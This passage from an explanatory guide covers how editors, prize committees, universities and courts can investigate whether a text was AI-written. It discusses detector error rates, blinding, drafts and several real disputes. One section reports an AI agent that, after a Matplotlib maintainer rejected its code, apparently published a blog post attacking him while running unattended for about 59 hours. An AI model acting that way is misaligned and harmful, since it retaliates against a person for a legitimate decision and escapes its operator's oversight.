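Those writers were well-known bloggers, short-fiction authors and scientists, and students or engineers might overlap more with AI text. The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied are closer to Garland's case, and Pangram labelled as "AI" at most 0.1% of the essays written before ChatGPT. If Pangram would have caught 80% of AI essays on the same questions, at most about 0.13% of those applicants wrote within 0.05 of AI text. But Garland expects more overlap when a task restricts what people can write, as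 an inspection template does.

Even a small overlap could matter greatly to the writers in it. Suppose 0.5% of engineers write within 0.05 of AI text and a detector has a sensitivity of 90%. Each of these engineers would face a false-positive rate of at least 85%, but together they might raise the average for all engineers by only about 0.4 percentage points. For one of them, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of at most 90 / 85, or about 1.06, instead of the 150 that might be calculated from the average. The editor could check for this by running the detector on several of the suspected engineer's reports from before ChatGPT.

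## Using the methods in an investigation

The newspaper editor needs to decide how to investigate the footbridge report before anyone tests it, because some mistakes can't be undone. Saving over the only copy can erase part of its history, and an analyst who has heard what the editor suspects can't forget it.

| Step | What the editor does | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the file | Keeps an untouched original and works on a copy | Lost metadata, later tampering, altered formatting |
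| 2. Write down the plan | Lists the possible origins, the method and the threshold | Choosing a method because it gives the expected answer |
| 3. Keep the analyst blind | Hides the suspicion and gives the files neutral names | Seeing what one expects to see |
| 4. Add texts of known origin | Mixes in reports by engineers and by models | Mistaking normal inspection prose for machine prose |
| 5. Report every result | Gives error rates, limits and unfavourable findings | Overstating the evidence |
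| 6. Look for evidence of process | Asks for drafts, version history, logs and an interview | Treating a style as proof of how someone wrote the text |

### Preserving the file and planning the test

The editor should record when and how the report arrived, then calculate a hash of the file. A hash is a short code that changes if even one comma in the file changes, so a matching hash later shows that the file has not changed.

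A word-processor file may also contain its author's name, its creation date and the total editing time. These details can mislead, because the name might belong to whoever made the template, and four minutes of editing for twelve pages could mean that someone pasted in a draft from another program.

The written plan should include all seven possible origins, not just "person" and "machine". It should name the detector's version, state the threshold and say what the editor will conclude from each result. For instance, the editor might decide in advance to treat conflicting results from two detectors as inconclusive. Otherwise, the editor would be tempted to believe whichever result fit the original suspicion.

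### Why the analyst should not know the suspicion

Experts in other forensic fields have changed their conclusions after hearing about a case. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match years earlier. They told the examiners that the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer called them a match.

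An analyst who knows that the editor suspects a chatbot might similarly give too much weight to an even tone. The editor can reduce this risk by mixing the report with 20 inspection reports that engineers wrote before ChatGPT was released and asking the analyst to rank all 21 from most to least machine-like. If the disputed report were no different from the rest, its chance of being ranked first would be 1 in 21, or about 5%.

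Ranking first would therefore be some evidence that the report is unusual, but not necessarily that a machine wrote it. The report might be newer than the others or follow another company's template. Adding 20 reports by language models to the comparison would help to show whether the difference suggests machine writing.

The analyst can also use the known reports to estimate a rough error rate. But even if the analyst wrongly flagged none of the 20 engineers' reports, the true false-positive rate could be about 14%.

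Blinding is harder when the text describes a famous accident. The editor could remove the name of the bridge and the date, as long as they do the same in the known reports. When investigators use software, the person who chooses its settings and interprets its output still needs to be blinded.

### Drafts, logs and interviews

A version history can show a twelve-page report growing over three weeks, with false starts and deletions. This pattern is much more likely if a person composed the report than if someone pasted in finished AI text. It isn't conclusive, because someone can slowly retype a chatbot's answer. A missing history doesn't prove that AI wrote the report, since a person may have drafted it by hand.

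Extensive human work doesn't rule out AI use either. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) says his book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He later found problems with 26 quotations, and he attributes invented quotes in the book to AI.

Citations to sources that don't exist can be better evidence than style because anyone can check them. In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert's declaration in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a case about a law on deepfakes. The declaration cited articles that did not exist, which the opposing lawyers could discover just by looking for them. The expert acknowledged using GPT-4o to help prepare it.

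For the footbridge report, the editor should also ask for evidence of the inspection, such as dated photographs, instrument readings and a record of access to the site. An interview can cover what the report leaves out. Somebody who inspected the bridge should be able to explain where the corrosion began and why they ruled out a cracked bearing, even if a chatbot wrote every sentence of the report. Poor answers would suggest that the person didn't do the inspection, though nerves or a bad memory can also cause them.

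### The withdrawn Falade novel

Jerry Falade is a Nigerian doctoral student in Texas whose first crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, attracted a 14-way auction in 2026. Minotaur, an imprint of the publisher Macmillan, offered more than $2 million. His agents withdrew the book at the end of July. Duke (2026) reports in *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million*, for the public radio station KERA, that an editor had accused Falade of using AI to write parts of it.

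The main document in the case is an email from the agents to publishers, which the Guardian saw, according to People of Color in Tech's *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (2026). The agents wrote that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion". Vanguard's *Nigerian author Jerry Falade loses $2m book deal over AI allegations* (2026) also quotes them as saying they had previously accepted Falade's assurance that he hadn't used AI in writing or editing.

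Falade denies using AI to write the book. In *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*, Illingworth (2026) quotes him as saying he is "completely innocent" and complaining that "no one asked me anything". That complaint is hard to reconcile with the agents' statement that they discussed AI with him, unless he meant that nobody asked after the rumours began.

The SmarterArticles blog post *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) adds that Falade has cited time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages, and that the agency ran no detector. It also suggests a commercial reason for the withdrawal. US copyright doesn't protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship, so a publisher could pay millions for rights that turn out to be incomplete.

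The agents said in their email that they could not verify the book's history, which is different from finding that AI wrote it. The withdrawal therefore adds no evidence against Falade beyond whatever led to it. We would learn far more from an independent examination of his drafts.

### Literary prizes and publishers

The Caine Prize for African Writing examined an author's drafts. Simbarashe Kundizeza won the $10,000 prize in October 2026 for his story "The Blue Fighter". The Atlantic then reported that Pangram had labelled all of the story AI-generated except an excerpt from another writer's poem. Kundizeza denied the allegation.

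The Caine Prize opened a review on 11 October and confirmed the award a month later. Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, reports for the Associated Press that the review included interviews with Kundizeza and analysis of the drafts' metadata. The organisers called the evidence clear. They also announced that publishers submitting stories, and all shortlisted writers, would have to make declarations about AI.

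If the review was right, this was a serious false positive by a detector with some of the lowest measured error rates.

Other disputes have ended with less certainty. Granta magazine asked the chatbot Claude about a story that had won a Commonwealth prize. According to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026), Claude answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". The author insisted that the work was his own, and the Commonwealth Foundation stood by him. Granta's Sigrid Rausing conceded that the truth might never come out. Claude's answer was weak evidence because its error rate on human-written stories was unknown.

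In September 2026, France's Prix Goncourt removed a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien from its longlist. AFP's *French literary prize removes novel from longlist after AI claims* (2026) reports that he denied using AI and said he was preparing a file with his publishers to prove he had not. By October he had stopped compiling the evidence, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026), which also mentions separate plagiarism claims. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that the German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed AI use. Stopping was not an admission that he had used AI, since compiling such a file takes time and may not persuade anyone.

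Hachette pulled the horror novel *Shy Girl* shortly after the New York Times approached it with evidence of AI use, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI discourse rages publishing has more questions than answers* (2026). There was still no consensus about how the book had been written when the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) appeared in April. A cancellation reflects how much risk the publisher was willing to take, so an investigator shouldn't count it as a confirmed case of AI writing.

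### A student's case in court

In January 2026 a New York state court overturned Adelphi University's finding that a first-year student had used AI to write a history essay. A professor had relied on Turnitin's detector. The student denied the charge and presented results from other detectors that indicated a human author. The judge found no valid basis for the university's decision and ordered the university to clear the student's record.

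The court was reviewing whether the university had acted reasonably, so it did not set a general rule on the accuracy of detectors. But the case shows why a disciplinary panel should examine more than a score. A false accusation can also be expensive to reverse, and a student without money for a lawyer might have had to accept the finding.

### Did an AI agent write the attack?

A different dispute began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. A blog post then appeared under the agent's name, attacking him for the rejection. Readers wondered whether the agent had acted alone or whether a person had written or ordered the post.

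Shambaugh found that the account's activity had continued day and night for about 59 hours. An anonymous person later claimed to run the agent and denied telling it to write the attack.

The activity log is good evidence that software was running unattended for much of that time. It can't show who had the idea for the post, because the operator could have sent a single instruction during those 59 hours. The agent's complete prompts and logs could show whose idea it was, if the operator had not edited them. A detector could at best have shown that a model generated the wording.

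### Expert evidence in American courts

US federal judges use a test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) to decide whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the test to experts whose knowledge is technical rather than scientific. Mikros lists the factors a judge may consider, and the table shows how they apply to the two kinds of method.

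| Factor | Stylometry | AI-text detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Can others test it? | Yes, on texts of known origin | Yes, but a company may change or withdraw the version |
| Have researchers published and reviewed it? | Yes, over decades | Partly, though companies keep some details secret |
| Does it have a known error rate? | Only where someone has tested similar texts | For some versions and genres |
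| Do standards control its use? | Few, and analysts choose their own features | No shared thresholds or definitions of "AI" |
| Do specialists accept it? | In general, though not every application | They disagree |

Courts can also admit only part of a stylometric analysis. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), a federal court in New Jersey let an FBI analyst describe similarities between texts but not give an opinion on who had written the disputed ones.

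Mikros considers current AI-text detectors vulnerable under *Daubert* because they make errors on text by non-native writers and some are easy to evade. Recent commercial detectors do much better on some texts, so this objection doesn't apply equally to all of them. But an expert who offered a detector's result on the footbridge report would still need its error rate on inspection reports.

A party might try to avoid these questions by submitting a detector's printout without an expert. In August 2025 the committee responsible for federal court rules published a draft Rule 707 for public comment. It would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony.

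### The test in England and Wales

Criminal courts in England and Wales may exclude expert opinion that lacks a sufficiently reliable basis. Under the courts' practice directions, judges should consider factors including the quality of the data, how safe the expert's inference is, and whether the opinion allows for the method's margin of uncertainty.

These factors would expose many of the same weaknesses. An expert could accurately report that a detector had labelled the document "AI" but then draw the unsafe inference that the engineer never visited the bridge. Applying the factors might also have kept out CUSUM, which English courts accepted in the 1990s before anyone had tested it properly.

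Newspapers, prize committees and universities don't have to apply either country's test, but they can still ask the questions in those tests, especially the one about error rates, before doing anything that could damage someone's reputation.

### The action against Workado

A detector's advertised accuracy can be badly wrong. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose content, barely better than tossing a coin.

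The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the model behind its paid product to classify academic writing, although the company promoted the product for a much wider range of texts. This is another example of the problem of unfamiliar genres.

The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about its detectors' effectiveness without reliable evidence. The company also had to notify eligible customers about the settlement. The order applies only to Workado and doesn't certify anyone else's figures.

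### Should institutions use detectors?

The University of Kentucky's CELT, a centre that advises teachers, recommends against using AI detectors to assess students. It points out that a detector has no source to show, unlike a plagiarism checker, which can show the passage a student may have copied.

CELT also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much even when they know its limits. Uploading a student's work can raise privacy and intellectual property problems. Students whose AI use escapes detection face no scrutiny, while others have to defend themselves.

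The Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. The broadcaster ABC reported later that year that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university dismissed around a quarter of all referrals after investigation. Not every dismissal means that a detector was wrong, but each student had to go through the process, and the university asked some of them for handwritten notes and internet search histories.

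Asking students for evidence of their writing process has drawbacks too. Search histories can reveal a person's health or religion, and CELT notes that tracking how students write has limitations and risks. It would be fairer to tell students in advance which records to keep, accept several kinds, and not treat missing drafts as proof of guilt.

Some editors now use AI detectors to screen submissions, according to *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026), though writers say the tools have wrongly flagged their work. An editor with thousands of submissions can't interview every author, and most people who judge by eye do little better than guessing. Banning detectors could leave editors with worse evidence.

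Even CELT accepts that some research shows detectors working well on unmodified text written entirely by AI, and it mentions instructors who use them carefully and openly. The case for screening is strongest when a flag leads only to a closer reading and the writer can respond. It is weaker when an editor silently rejects everything above a threshold, because honest writers would never learn why they were rejected and the editor would never discover the mistakes.

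Organisers can also require writers to declare whether they used AI, as the Caine Prize will now do. A declaration makes the rules clearer and gives the organiser grounds to act if it is false. It can't stop anyone from lying, though, and a writer who only used a spelling checker might have to answer yes to a vague question such as "Did you use AI?"

### Dismissing a genuine document

Suppose the footbridge report is accurate and the town council would prefer to ignore it. An official could paste it into several detectors, publish the one result that labeled it AI-written, and suggest that a chatbot invented the corroded cable. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people get from dismissing real evidence as fake.

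The editor can answer by publishing the results of every test and, more importantly, by having someone inspect the cable. If it is corroded, people who use similar bridges need to know, whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

Checking a source's identity can help expose a fabricated document. In January 2026 a supposed whistleblower from a food-delivery company sent the journalist Casey Newton a plausible 18-page technical document and a photograph of an employee badge. Newton checked the photograph and found Google's SynthID watermark, a sign that someone had generated or altered it with Google's AI, which helped expose the hoax.

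### Exposing an anonymous source

An investigation into who wrote a leak can harm the person who sent it. In *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012), Narayanan and colleagues tried to identify which of 100,000 bloggers had written anonymous posts. Their method was right in more than 20% of cases, and when it could leave cases unanswered, its precision rose above 80%. An employer with only thirty engineers and years of their reports would have a much easier task.

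Language models can also use clues in what people write about. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that linked accounts using such details. At a precision of 90%, it identified up to 68% of the people in a test, while the best older method identified almost none. A source who disguised their style completely could therefore still reveal their identity by mentioning the one day they were alone on the bridge.

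The editor may not need to know which engineer wrote the report. The analyst can investigate whether a model wrote it by comparing it with reports by many engineers and many models, without naming a suspect. A comparison with one engineer's earlier work could be more informative, but it would create a record that a court, a hacker or the employer might obtain. The editor should run that comparison only if the source agrees or the answer is clearly worth the risk.

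The editor should also avoid uploading a confidential leak to an online detector, which may store the text. A program that runs on the newspaper's computer is safer, but most of the commercial detectors with the best results are online services. Before showing the report to anyone else, the editor should remove identifying metadata from the copy and keep the original secure. Publishing a summary instead of the full text gives an employer less writing to compare.

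Some sources will try to protect themselves by having a chatbot rewrite their report before they send it. This can hide their personal style, and it can also lead a detector to correctly label a genuine leak as AI-written. The editor should ask the source about this over a secure channel before rejecting the report because of the label.
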